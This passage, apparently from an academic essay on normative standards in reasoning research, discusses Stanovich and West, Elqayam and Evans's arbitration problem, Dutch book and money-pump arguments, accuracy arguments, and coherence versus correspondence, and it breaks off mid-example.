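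A person who accepts the principle still has to decide which choice to change. Choosing Gambles 1 and 3 satisfies it, and so does choosing Gambles 2 and 4. Savage decided between these pairs by consulting his taste, and someone bolder could have kept Gamble 4 and given up Gamble 1. Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about a person who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. The person must change at least one choice to be transitive, but transitivity does not determine which one. This is a serious problem for policies that steer people away from "what people would themselves call errors", as the economist Richard Thaler puts it, because an official can know that someone's choices conflict without knowing which one to steer them away from.

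People also accept rules too readily for acceptance to be a standard on its own. The figures from the online experiment by Bayle and colleagues imply that at least 29% of participants accepted both the axiom of irrelevant alternatives and its opposite. If such a person chooses A from A, B and C, the axiom requires them to choose A again when only A and B are offered, while its opposite requires B, so either choice breaks a rule they accepted.

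## Whether facts about reasoners can settle how they ought to reason

An endorsement test gives every participant's opinion of a rule the same weight. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed giving more weight to some people's answers. They counted it as evidence for a standard if people who reason better, or who understand the problem better, are more likely to give the answer that standard prescribes.

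### The answers of better reasoners

In *Who Is Rational?* (1999), Stanovich argued that if people's answers move in some direction as their understanding improves, that direction is a clue to which standard is right. The idea came partly from reversing the reasoning in Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study of Savage's axiom, which examined whether people accept a sound principle more readily once they understand it.

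*Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2001) uses differences between people to test four common excuses for answers that break a standard: participants had a passing lapse of attention, the task needed more memory or computation than they had, the researchers applied the wrong standard, or participants understood the task differently. In two studies, scores on eight tasks correlated at about 0.25 to 0.40, whereas if lapses were the whole explanation, people who went wrong on one task would be no more likely than others to go wrong on another. One of the tasks was Wason's card task. Another asked whether a conclusion follows from its premises when logic and belief conflict, as in "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk". That argument is valid, although whales do not walk.

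To test the other excuses, the two researchers compared people's answers with their general ability, usually measured by scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. More able people should do better if a task is simply too demanding, but no better, and perhaps worse, if the answers are judged by the wrong standard.

More intelligent people did better on many tasks. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, intelligence correlates at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 with performance on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. These correlations are modest, since at 0.3 the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the better reasoner only about 60% of the time. In one of Stanovich and West's studies, the 29 students who obeyed the conjunction rule in the Linda problem scored an average of 82 points higher on the SAT than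 the 121 who broke it.

The pattern reversed on two base-rate problems, the cab problem and one about an HIV test. Students who relied heavily on the witness or the test result, and gave little weight to the base rate, tended to have higher ability scores. By Stanovich's principle, this counts against the Bayesian answers. That may be fair for the cab problem, where the right figure depends on what one assumes about the witness. It is much less plausible for a medical test with known error rates, where counting cases confirms the Bayesian answer. People with higher ability can evidently share a mistake, or even make it more often than others.

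Ability made little difference on other tasks. In seven studies published in 2008, the same two researchers found it largely unrelated to anchoring, to the effects of describing a choice in terms of gains or losses, and to the preference for certainty that violates expected utility theory. It was also unrelated to the conjunction effect when different people judged the two statements about Linda. Nobody concludes that letting a random number influence an estimate is sensible, so the lack of a correlation cannot be a good reason to reject a standard. But it also means that the method cannot help people decide whether to accept the axioms of choice, which is where they most need help.

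Another problem with using ability scores as a guide is that the answer keys for ability tests come largely from the same logic and mathematics that researchers use to mark reasoning tasks. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that tests of rationality usually contain unfamiliar problems, and that solving unfamiliar problems is what psychologists mean by fluid intelligence. We should therefore expect some correlation between ability and rationality scores, whether or not the standard deserves any authority.

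Looking at what people do after an explanation avoids this problem but creates another. In the Osnabrück experiment, Savage's argument for the sure-thing principle did better in percentage terms, but about as many people moved away from the principle as towards it. Anyone using the direction of movement as evidence has to decide whether to compare percentages or numbers of people, and whether the two arguments improved understanding equally.

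### The arbitration problem

Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, object to the whole strategy. Their target is "normativism", the view that researchers should measure human thinking against a system such as logic or probability theory, and that people ought to conform to it. The argument has three steps:

1. Most tasks in reasoning research fit more than one standard.
2. Data about behaviour can help researchers choose between descriptions of behaviour, but not between standards.
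3. A researcher who uses such data to support a standard is therefore inferring what ought to be from what is.

Some tasks, such as memory tests, have a single standard. Nearly everyone also agrees that "If it snows, the path will be icy; it snows" entails "The path will be icy". But the argument "The path will be icy; therefore, if it snows, the path will be icy" is valid in one leading theory of reasoning and invalid in theories based on probability. Psychologists who hold different theories therefore disagree about whether a participant who rejects it has made a mistake.

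Other tasks lack even a usual standard. In puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, an islander might say, "I am a knave, and snow is black." Since snow is not black, the whole statement is false by ordinary logic, so the speaker is a knave. But "I am a knave" is paradoxical by itself, because neither a knight nor a knave could say it. Most participants said they could not tell what the speaker was. Logicians have invented many systems for dealing with paradoxical sentences, and Elqayam and Evans see little reason to prefer any one for marking the participants' answers.

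They call the difficulty of choosing between such standards the arbitration problem. Data cannot solve it, though psychologists are tempted to try because they usually settle disagreements that way. If one theory predicts that people will turn over the 4 in Wason's task and another predicts the 7, an experiment can show which theory describes people better, but not which card people *should* turn over. Hume made the general point that an "ought" does not follow from an "is" alone. For example, people naturally fear heights, but it does not follow that they should not fly. That conclusion needs the extra premise that people should obey their natural fears, which somebody would have to defend.

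Grammar provides a model for separating questions about how people reason from questions about how they ought to reason. Schoolteachers condemn "I don't know nothing", but a linguist describing African American Vernacular English has to include the double negative, because it is part of how speakers of that variety use the language. Cohen had used a comparison between reasoning and language to argue that people's competence sets the standard. Elqayam and Evans use the comparison to argue that a theory of competence is only a description.

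### Two conclusions from one set of cards

Elqayam and Evans object that two research programmes they otherwise admire infer how people ought to reason from how they do reason. Stanovich and West observed that participants of higher ability chose the A and the 7 more often in the card task, and concluded that logic was the right standard for it. Oaksford and Chater, as Elqayam and Evans read them, argued that Bayesian probability is the right standard because people behave roughly as it requires and their behaviour is successful.

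The two programmes drew opposite conclusions about the same task because they focused on different participants. Only about 10% to 20% of people give the logical answer, whereas the theory of optimal data selection accounts for what most do. The data on card choices cannot settle whether the able minority or the majority should set the standard. This seems to me the best part of the critique, since it does not depend on whether every inference from "is" to "ought" is a fallacy.

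Philosophers disagree about whether facts about reasoners can settle how they ought to reason, as Elqayam and Evans acknowledge. John Searle argued that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. The promise is a fact about what Jones said, but it also creates an obligation. Stanovich could similarly connect facts to standards with the premise that people who understand a problem better are more likely to be right about it. This premise is reasonable, and most of us rely on it when we believe mathematicians.

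Choosing the standard that abler people favour assumes that they tend to be right, which is hardest to check where the method is most useful. Researchers can test the assumption on questions that counting can settle, but they don't need abler people's opinion on those. When Savage and Allais disagree about an axiom, there is no independent answer to test it against. Stanovich admitted in 1999 that the method might involve a fallacy of this kind, and by 2011 he and West no longer used it to choose between standards.

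How abler people reason may be better evidence of what a task requires than of which standard people ought to follow. In a 2010 experiment that Elqayam and Evans describe in their reply to critics, abler participants were better at setting aside their beliefs and following an argument's logical structure, but only when the instructions told them to reason deductively. They were apparently better at doing what the experimenter asked. If abler people choose the A and the 7, this suggests that the instructions ask for a logical test of the four cards, but it does not show that everyone should approach general claims in that way.

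### How standards may distort research

Elqayam and Evans also think that concern with standards has made psychology worse, in three ways:

- Researchers assume that people have the rules of good reasoning built into their minds, so they give unfamiliar problems to people with no training. To solve a typical Bayesian problem, a participant must know or work out Bayes' theorem and then do the multiplication. Elqayam and Evans would rather start with lawyers, doctors and engineers and ask how they learned to reason.
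- Researchers report whether answers were correct and lose sight of what people did.
- Researchers prefer problems with a clear right answer and neglect others that philosophers find important, such as sentences with one "if" inside another.

When researchers record only whether answers are correct, they can give the same score to people who disagree on every question. This happens with a common way of scoring inferences from "if". Participants say whether they accept each of the four standard inferences, two of which are valid. Someone who accepts all four gets two right, as does someone who rejects all four.

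Researchers sometimes treat a correct answer as a sign of slow, deliberate thinking and an error as a sign of quick intuition. Elqayam and Evans call this the "ought-is fallacy" because it means inferring how people thought from how they should have answered. A quick guess can be right, and a gambler who deliberates carefully can still be wrong if he relies on a bad rule such as the "law of averages".

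These are good reasons to record more than correct answers, but weaker reasons to give up standards, because researchers can report the four inferences separately and still say which are valid. Fuller and Samuels, in a commentary published with the article, point out that a psychologist could make the ought-is mistake without judging anyone, just by wrongly assuming that deliberate thinking always follows probability theory. McNair and Feeney add that psychologists have learned a good deal about how people represent statistical information from research on base-rate neglect, where answers are marked right or wrong in the usual way.

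### A psychology without verdicts

Elqayam and Evans instead recommend "descriptivism", under which psychologists would describe and predict how people think without judging whether they think well. Psychologists could still use logic and probability theory as descriptive tools. Similarly, someone can say that a calculator adds numbers, and explain how its chip does so, without claiming that calculators ought to add.

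Their own work on "if" follows this approach. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that people judge "if p, then q" by supposing that p is true and asking how strongly they then believe q. Evans and his colleagues turned this suggestion into a hypothesis about what "if" leads people to imagine. Experiments can test this hypothesis whether or not people ought to interpret "if" in Ramsey's way.

Belief revision is another example. Bayes' theorem implies that the order in which a juror hears evidence should not affect the juror's final belief. In experiments it often does, and the earliest or latest evidence has too much influence by the Bayesian standard. Elqayam and Evans think that calling this irrational doesn't explain it, and that researchers should look for the mechanism.

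They accept standards in applied work. A therapist who teaches probability to a pathological gambler has already judged that the gambling does harm, and the treatment can be effective. They think a scientist who only wants to know why people gamble has no use for that judgement, except perhaps as a reason to study the topic.

### Tasks with one right answer

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed 29 commentaries on the article, many of them critical. In *Undisputed norms and normal errors in human thinking*, Girotto (2011) describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people heard a list of 19 men's names and 20 women's names and judged that there were more men. The arbitration problem does not arise here, because no rival theory of arithmetic makes 19 greater than 20. Girotto also notes that developmental psychologists need a standard to say that children's reasoning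 improves with age rather than just changes.

Crupi and Girotto later objected to a different part of the argument. They agree that choosing between standards requires arguments from outside psychology, but they think the best-known disputes hardly ever depended on that choice. Experiments can investigate questions such as whether participants misread the Linda problem, and pursuing that one led to a better understanding of the error.

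This reply works well for the disputes that Crupi and Girotto discuss, but not for the Allais choices, where people can understand both the gambles and the axiom and still disagree about whether to obey it. The arbitration problem is therefore real but less common than Elqayam and Evans suggest. It is most serious in the study of choice, although most of their examples come from the study of logic.

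### Goals as facts

Oaksford and Chater (2011), in *The "is-ought fallacy" fallacy*, deny making the argument that Elqayam and Evans attribute to them. Their method, rational analysis, begins with assumptions about a person's goal, surroundings and mental limits. The researcher works out the best behaviour under those assumptions, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ. If the goal is to visit every town on a map by the shortest route, it is a fact that a certain route is best, but this does not imply that anyone has a duty to visit the towns.

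According to Oaksford and Chater, the authority of probability theory comes from separate arguments about consistency, not from experiments. Elqayam and Evans welcomed this answer but found it hard to reconcile with Oaksford and Chater's 2007 book, which describes standards of rationality as "not prior to, but rather developed as part of" the explanation of data.

The reply defends rational analysis as a method of explanation, but it also limits how far the method can justify the choice of the 4. The theory's success in predicting choices is some evidence that people who chose the 4 were trying to learn about a whole deck. The theory does not address whether they *ought* to have had that goal. A good fit between theory and behaviour can therefore explain an answer without showing that it was right.

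### Standards as instruments

Several commentators defended a limited role for standards, which Elqayam and Evans call "soft normativism". Hahn gives the example of perception research, in which scientists calculate how well an ideal observer could do with the information that reaches the eye. They then add known human limitations to the model, one at a time, until it performs as people do. The ideal helps them identify what the visual system lacks, and they can use it without criticising anyone for falling short of it.

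Stupple and Ball use logic in a similar way. In their studies, people who correctly rejected invalid arguments with believable conclusions took longer than people who accepted them. Correct answers therefore suggested extra thinking, which the researchers could check against response times and eye movements. Elqayam and Evans accept this use of standards. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how researchers should talk about their results, since both sides would collect the same response times and explain them in much the same way.

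### Measuring people by their own goals

Elqayam and Evans keep the word "rational" in the term "instrumental rationality", which they define as "behaving in such a way as to achieve one's personal goals" and regard as descriptive. To explain why, they distinguish two uses of words like "ought". "Poverty should not exist" expresses a value judgement, whereas "You must take the second exit from the roundabout" only gives drivers directions to their destination.

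Schurz replies that instructions of the second kind depend on values too. If an aim is worth pursuing and an action is necessary for it, the action gets its value from the aim. Even "Poverty should not exist" serves a further aim, that people should not suffer. In *Normative models in psychology are here to stay*, Stanovich (2011) objects that Elqayam and Evans cannot keep goals while rejecting the formal rules, because people who break the rules achieve less of what they want. For example, someone with circular preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each looked attractive.

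In their response, Elqayam and Evans concede that the boundary between the two kinds of "ought" may be hard to define. They explain that they meant only that the mind has mechanisms that pursue goals and often achieve them. This claim is descriptive, but they also write that persistent gamblers show an "apparent lack of instrumental rationality", which sounds like a criticism.

It is easy to slide from describing behaviour to criticising it. Suppose a man wants to catch a train, knows that only the four o'clock bus will get him to the station on time, and stays at home. All of this is fact. To say that he acted irrationally is to add a standard, namely that people should take the necessary means to their ends or else give up the ends. Few people would reject that standard, but a record of what the man wanted and did would not prove it.

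The researcher must also decide which goals to count. Suppose a woman goes to a casino to win money and to enjoy herself, and she loses €50 but has a wonderful evening. She has achieved only one of her two goals. Observing her more closely might reveal which goal mattered more to her, but if she has no settled ranking, the researcher cannot derive one from the data alone. The arbitration problem can thus recur even when psychologists judge people entirely by those people's own aims.

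### Several kinds of rationality

One response is to stop looking for a single correct standard. Hortal argued in 2025 that there are several kinds of rationality and that none of them reduces to another. The kinds that Elqayam and Evans list include success in achieving one's own goals and behaviour that serves one's genes. A couple who use contraception because they do not want children do well by the first measure and badly by the second, and no further fact about them makes the two measures agree.

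If Hortal is right, some seemingly rival standards are compatible. In Wason's task, for example, the logical choice and the most informative choice serve different purposes. Researchers who report a bias would then have to specify which kind of rationality the person fell short of.

Pluralism is less helpful when a person can meet only one of the standards. Someone who may turn over only two cards has to leave either the 4 or the 7 unturned. In the laboratory, the instructions can settle which standard applies. People seldom get instructions for their own decisions, so a pluralist needs some other reason for putting one kind of rationality first.

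## Consistency as the standard

Researchers who have to prioritise one kind of rationality have usually chosen consistency, because they can check it without knowing the facts or the person's aims. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of a dry day has made a mistake, whatever the weather does. Similarly, researchers don't have to decide which drink is best to see that a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has broken the axiom of transitivity. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) uses consistency to measure the quality of people's decisions, partly because this requires no assumption about what is reasonable to want.

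This makes consistency convenient for researchers, but it gives nobody a reason to be consistent. Two well-known arguments for being consistent describe an opponent who can take money from an inconsistent person without risk.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. Suppose that each bet pays €1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false, and that a man will buy or sell any bet at a price equal to his confidence in the statement. He prices "Linda is a bank teller" at €0.40 and "Linda is a feminist bank teller" at €0.60. An opponent sells him the second bet for €0.60 and buys the first from him for €0.40, so he loses at least €0.20 whatever the truth about Linda is.

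| Linda is | He receives | He pays out | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a feminist bank teller | €1 | €1 | −€0.20 |
| a bank teller but not a feminist | €0 | €1 | −€1.20 |
| not a bank teller | €0 | €0 | −€0.20 |

The opponent needs no opinion about Linda, only the man's two prices.

A price for a combination can also be too low. *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* describes someone who is 60% confident in each of two statements but only 10% confident that both are true. Two statements that are each 60% likely must be true together at least 20% of the time. An opponent can therefore sell this person the two single bets for €0.60 each and buy the bet on both for €0.10. The person has spent a net €1.10 and can get back at most €1. No such set of bets exists against someone whose prices obey the laws of probability.

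### Trading in circles

The money pump is the corresponding argument for preferences. Suppose a woman owns painting A. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay €1 to swap a painting for one she prefers. She pays a dealer €1 to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now owns A again and is €3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

People who show what psychologists call preference reversal can be exploited in a similar way. Many people choose a lottery with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but ask a higher price for the second. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) describes a person who prefers lottery A to lottery B but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells her B for $5, gives her A in exchange for B, and then buys A back for $3, leaving her with no lottery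 ticket and $2 less than she started with.

Both arguments assume that people act on every price or preference they report, but someone can state a probability without offering to bet on it. The man with the Linda bets could refuse to gamble, or could notice after the first bet that the second would guarantee a loss.

They also assume an exploiter who knows the person's prices and can trade at them. The economists Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, use such a trader to measure inconsistency but call the trader "a fictional character".

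The simplest money pump also works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose the woman knows that the dealer will make up to three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. At the second offer she holds C, and she can see that accepting B would lead her to accept A. She prefers C to A, so she refuses. She has paid €1 for a painting she likes better.

Even with foresight, she loses money to a more persistent dealer, who makes three offers whatever she answers and always offers the painting she prefers to her current one. If she refuses any one of the three and accepts the others, she ends up with B instead of A. She would rather pay another €1 and have A, so she accepts each offer and knowingly loses €3. She could have kept A without paying anything by refusing all three, but only if she could stick to that plan when each new offer looked attractive.

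Defenders can also argue that the loss is only a sign of inconsistent preferences, which are faulty even if nobody exploits them. Someone who values the bet on "feminist bank teller" above the bet on "bank teller" prefers the worse bet. This reply works well for the Linda bets, but less well for the paintings. The woman might say that she compares A with B by colour and C with A by size, and ask what is wrong with that if nobody is going to exploit her.

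### The cost of being inconsistent

Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that inconsistency harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps, none of which described anyone being continually exploited. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether the reversals cost people money. Searches on other axioms produced almost nothing, apart from some negotiation studies in which the results could affect students' grades. In 2011, one of them asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look.

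These results mostly show that researchers had rarely looked. Arkes and colleagues say themselves that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. The four experiments that did test for costs are more informative, because in them the experimenters acted as the exploiter:

- In one, the rate of preference reversals fell from 33% to about half that after three rounds of exploitation, and to below 5% after nine.
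- In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.
- In a third, all but 2 of 54 participants had stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds.
- In the fourth, people reversed their preferences as often as before, but the average cost of each reversal fell by 39%.

Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid such losses. But the same experiments show that inconsistency costs people money when someone exploits it. The speed of the change also suggests that most participants were not attached to their original answers. Without an exploiter, people may have nothing to learn from. In one study that used real money but no exploiter, reversals were as common after six rounds as at the start.

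Supermarket records give some idea of how much money is at stake in inconsistent choices outside the laboratory. Suppose coffee costs €2 a packet and tea €1 in June, and the prices swap in July. A household buys four packets of coffee and one of tea in June, then one of coffee and four of tea in July. It spends €9 each month, although the other month's basket would have cost €6. Its June choice implies that it prefers the June basket, and its July choice implies the opposite. A trader who could deal with the household at both months' prices would make €3 on each basket.

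Echenique and colleagues found conflicts of this kind in 396 of 494 American households over two years. A trader could typically have extracted about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 a month, which was small enough for errors in the recorded prices to explain. Some households may also have changed their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the axioms apply to preferences at one moment, so someone who wants coffee in June and tea in July has not broken them.

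Some evidence suggests that people who choose consistently do better financially. Choi and colleagues had 1,182 Dutch adults divide points between two accounts 25 times, at varying rates of exchange. Participants knew that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. Among people with similar incomes, education and occupations, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This is a correlation, and something else, such as skill with numbers, could produce both.

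Choi and colleagues believe that the consistency score reflects an ability to decide well in many areas of life. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested a similar idea with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They compared each customer's consistency in 22 experimental choices, like those in the Dutch study, with their consistency in two years of buying meat and vegetables, and found no correlation. The supermarket purchases were more random than the experimental choices, which could hide a weak connection. But the result makes it risky to call someone a poor decision-maker because of a low score in one experiment.

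### Consistent and wrong

Arkes and colleagues also object that a person can be perfectly consistent and badly mistaken. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does has consistent beliefs. South Africa's government held a similar belief under President Thabo Mbeki, and by one estimate the delay in treatment led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1% sure that it does not is inconsistent, because the two figures add up to 100.9%. This person's beliefs are still a far better guide to treatment, and a bookmaker could use the inconsistency to take less than a cent from them on each pair of €1 bets.

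Defenders of consistency can accept that consistent reasoning may still be wrong, because they need only claim that inconsistency is a fault. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false. A person who notices the contradiction can learn this without new evidence about the world, but still doesn't know which belief to give up.

The accuracy argument that James Joyce published in 1998 makes a stronger claim about degrees of confidence. The two prices for the Linda bets show how it works. The man has 0.40 confidence in "bank teller" and 0.60 in "feminist bank teller". A second man has 0.50 in each, which is consistent if he is certain that Linda is a feminist. For each statement, the error is the difference between his confidence and 1 if it is true, or 0 if it is false. Squaring the errors and adding them gives these totals:

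| Linda is | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| a feminist bank teller | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| a bank teller but not a feminist | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| not a bank teller | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The second man's estimates are closer to the truth in every case. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) note in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* that every inconsistent set of estimates has at least one consistent alternative that is always closer to the truth. This argument does not depend on bets, a willingness to trade or anyone exploiting the inconsistency.

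The argument depends on how error is measured. If we add up the absolute differences instead of their squares, both men score 1.0 in the first and last rows, and no consistent pair of figures beats the original in every case. Defenders have a good reason to reject that measure, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70% confident of rain would minimise their expected absolute error by claiming to be certain. Still, anyone who accepts the accuracy argument also accepts a particular kind of loss function.

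The guaranteed improvement may also be tiny. For the person who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS, the nearest consistent figures are 99.45% and 0.55%, and adopting them would not change any medical decision. The argument does not favour consistent beliefs in general over inconsistent ones either. Confidences of 0.90 and 0.80 in the Linda statements are consistent, but if Linda is not a bank teller, their total error is 1.45, nearly three times the first man's.

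Whether consistent people are more accurate is a separate question. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied the beliefs of 125 academics, nearly all economists, about prostate cancer and the PSA blood test used to screen for it. The researchers found no correlation between the consistency of these beliefs under Bayes' theorem and their accuracy. The most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. But when Zhu and colleagues simulated the study using a model in which accuracy and consistency are connected, a sample of this kind showed the connection only 21% of the time.

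Zhu and colleagues had already found a connection between consistency and accuracy in a more sensitive test with 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts. Participants estimated how often, in 1,000 deals, three cards would include one, two or three suits, and answered similar questions about ranks and runs. The three estimates in each set should add up to 1,000. Perfectly accurate answers are automatically consistent, so the researchers compared each person's consistency on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. Of the 30 correlations calculated for each group, 25 were clearly positive for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts. None was clearly negative.

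Zhu and colleagues suggest that people who had more capacity for the task, or tried harder, may have been both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation therefore does not show that a person becomes more accurate by removing inconsistencies. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, reanalyses several experiments and provides better evidence that consistency has a practical use. In two of the experiments, 58 students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was, along with similar questions on other topics. The third figure should equal the sum of the first two. Collins and colleagues changed each person's answers to the nearest consistent set, then gave more weight in the group average to people whose original answers were more consistent. This weighting often made the average more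 accurate, but sometimes made it less accurate. Consistency on one task was a poor guide to accuracy on others.

### A standard that nobody can fully meet

Full consistency is also beyond anyone's ability. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each, which makes 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs of beliefs. Checking one pair per second would take about 156 eight-hour working days (Arkes and colleagues mistakenly say more than six years).

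Checking beliefs in pairs is not enough to show that they are all consistent. Any two of the statements "Anna or Ben took the key", "Anna did not take it" and "Ben did not take it" can be true together, but all three cannot. To be certain that a large set of beliefs is consistent, a person may have to consider every combination of true and false for the basic statements involved. With 300 statements there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods can avoid most of this work in many cases, but no known method is fast in every case.

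Leonard Savage noticed a related difficulty in his own theory. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can work out the answer from what they already know, so the theory requires them to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage thought some departures from the theory were inevitable and even "laudable". Tversky made a similar concession in 1969, writing that a method of choosing that sometimes produces circular preferences may be better than a consistent one once we account for effort and likely errors.

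An unreachable standard can still be useful for measuring how far a person is from it. Zhu and colleagues do this when they record how far the sum of three estimates is from 1,000. Almost any method of judgement also requires some consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a simple rule that Gigerenzer recommends, choosing between two options by the most reliable clue that separates them, which requires a consistent ranking of the clues. But if the time and effort of thinking count, an inconsistency does not show that the person should have removed it.

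### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that anyone can recognise an inconsistent choice without knowing the chooser's aims. In his example, which Arkes and colleagues adapt, a polite dinner guest is offered a basket with one apple left and takes nothing, though he would have taken an apple if there had been two. This violates the axiom of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a second apple not change his preference between taking an apple and taking nothing. But he is following a rule against taking the last one.

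A defender of a consistency axiom can answer an apparent violation by describing the options more fully. If a guest declines the last apple but takes one when there are two, the guest has not reversed a preference, because taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another are different acts. The choices in Allais's problem would also be consistent if winning nothing after giving up a guaranteed fortune is worse than simply winning nothing. Both redescriptions are fair. But if every difference between two situations may count, no choice is ever inconsistent, so the researcher has to decide which descriptions to allow. That requires knowing what the person cares about, and consistency was attractive as a standard because it seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

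### Small worlds and the founders' intentions

Some critics argue that the people who devised the axioms never meant them as universal requirements. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, Gigerenzer (2019) explains that Savage limited his theory to "small worlds", in which a person knows every possible future state and the consequences of each action. A lottery with 100 numbered tickets is a small world, but starting a company is not, because something may happen that nobody had considered.

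Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, says that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did not present their axioms as norms in any of the three editions of their book on game theory. He writes as "a contestant, not an observer", and the history is less one-sided than he suggests. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numbers for the value of outcomes, and their axioms give the conditions under which such numbers exist. But they also set out to define rational behaviour, which is a strange way to describe a purely descriptive or mathematical aim. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa took a middle position and called game theory "conditionally normative". They meant that it shows how people should act to achieve certain ends, not how they should act in an absolute sense.

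Savage treated his axioms as a guide to conduct, since he called his first answer to Allais an error and changed it when he saw that it violated them. This is consistent with limiting the axioms to small worlds, because Allais's gambles are a small world, as are most gambles in experiments on choice, which come with a full list of prizes and probabilities. The limit therefore does not excuse people who break the axioms in such experiments, but it is a reason not to treat their answers as evidence that they choose careers or pensions badly.

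The historical claim is even weaker for beliefs. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used betting arguments to defend the laws of probability as requirements on a person's confidence, and both published them before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book appeared in 1944. In any case, the founders' intentions cannot settle whether a rule is a good one. The accuracy argument gives a reason for keeping degrees of confidence consistent that does not depend on anyone's intentions. It has no counterpart for preferences, because a preference for tea over coffee is neither true nor false, so it cannot be more accurate than another preference.

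## Success in the world as the standard

Schurz and Hertwig use the example of a gambler to argue that consistency is too weak a requirement. A gambler like theirs might believe that a fair die has an even chance of landing on six. None of her beliefs contradicts another, yet when she takes even-money bets on six, she loses on average about 67 cents for every euro she stakes. Because her mistake is about the die, a standard has to compare her beliefs with the world to detect it.

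The psychologist Kenneth Hammond called the two standards coherence and correspondence. A person's judgement has coherence if its parts are consistent with one another, and correspondence if it agrees with the fact it is about. According to *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction* (Polonioli, 2015), Hammond's main example of research on correspondence was Egon Brunswik's work on how accurately people perceive their surroundings, and his main example of research on coherence was heuristics-and-biases research. The coherence label fits the Linda problem better than the question about Turkey's population, which has a factual answer.

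Later researchers broadened both terms. Some used "coherence" for agreement with any formal model, including the principle that a strength in one respect can always make up for a weakness in another. A buyer who rejects every house on a noisy street, however large its garden, violates that principle without contradicting themselves. "Correspondence" came to include speed, economy with information, reproductive success and successful dealings with other people. The broader meaning of "correspondence" matters most for preferences, which cannot correspond to anything in Hammond's sense. If reproductive success counts as correspondence, people's preferences in mates can be judged by how well they help them reproduce.

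Polonioli recommends dropping both terms and distinguishing rule-based from goal-based standards. People reason well by a rule-based standard if they follow the right norms, and by a goal-based standard if they achieve their goals. These labels make the disagreement between the two sides clearer, but accuracy has no fixed place in the scheme, since a true belief can be a goal in itself or a means to another goal. Polonioli also admits that psychologists have no clear, shared notion of a goal, which is a problem for a goal-based standard.

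### Accuracy is not a single objective

Researchers who agree that judgements should be accurate still have to decide how much each error counts. Suppose a bus is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 4 or 18 minutes late, and a commuter has to predict the delay with a single number. The median delay is 2 minutes and the mean is 5.

| Prediction | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4.2 | 53 |
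| 5 minutes | 5.2 | 44 |

The median is the better prediction if each minute of error is equally bad, and the mean is better if the penalty grows with the square of the error. This holds in general. For a prediction g,

average squared error = variance of the outcomes + (mean − g)²,

which is smallest when g is the mean. With absolute error, raising g by a little brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome below it. That is worth doing until half the outcomes lie on each side, which makes g the median. If only an exact hit counts, 2 minutes is right one day in five and 5 minutes is never right.

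A commuter who always predicts a 2-minute delay underestimates the delay by 3 minutes on average, which statisticians call a bias of −3. But that prediction is also the best one if every minute of error carries the same penalty, so a researcher who never stated the penalty has no grounds for calling it a mistake.

Errors in opposite directions can also differ in cost. Suppose a walker hears a rustle that may be a snake, and that ignoring a real snake is nine times as bad as jumping back from nothing. By the rule that applied to the biopsy, jumping is better when the probability p of a snake satisfies

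9 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 0.1.

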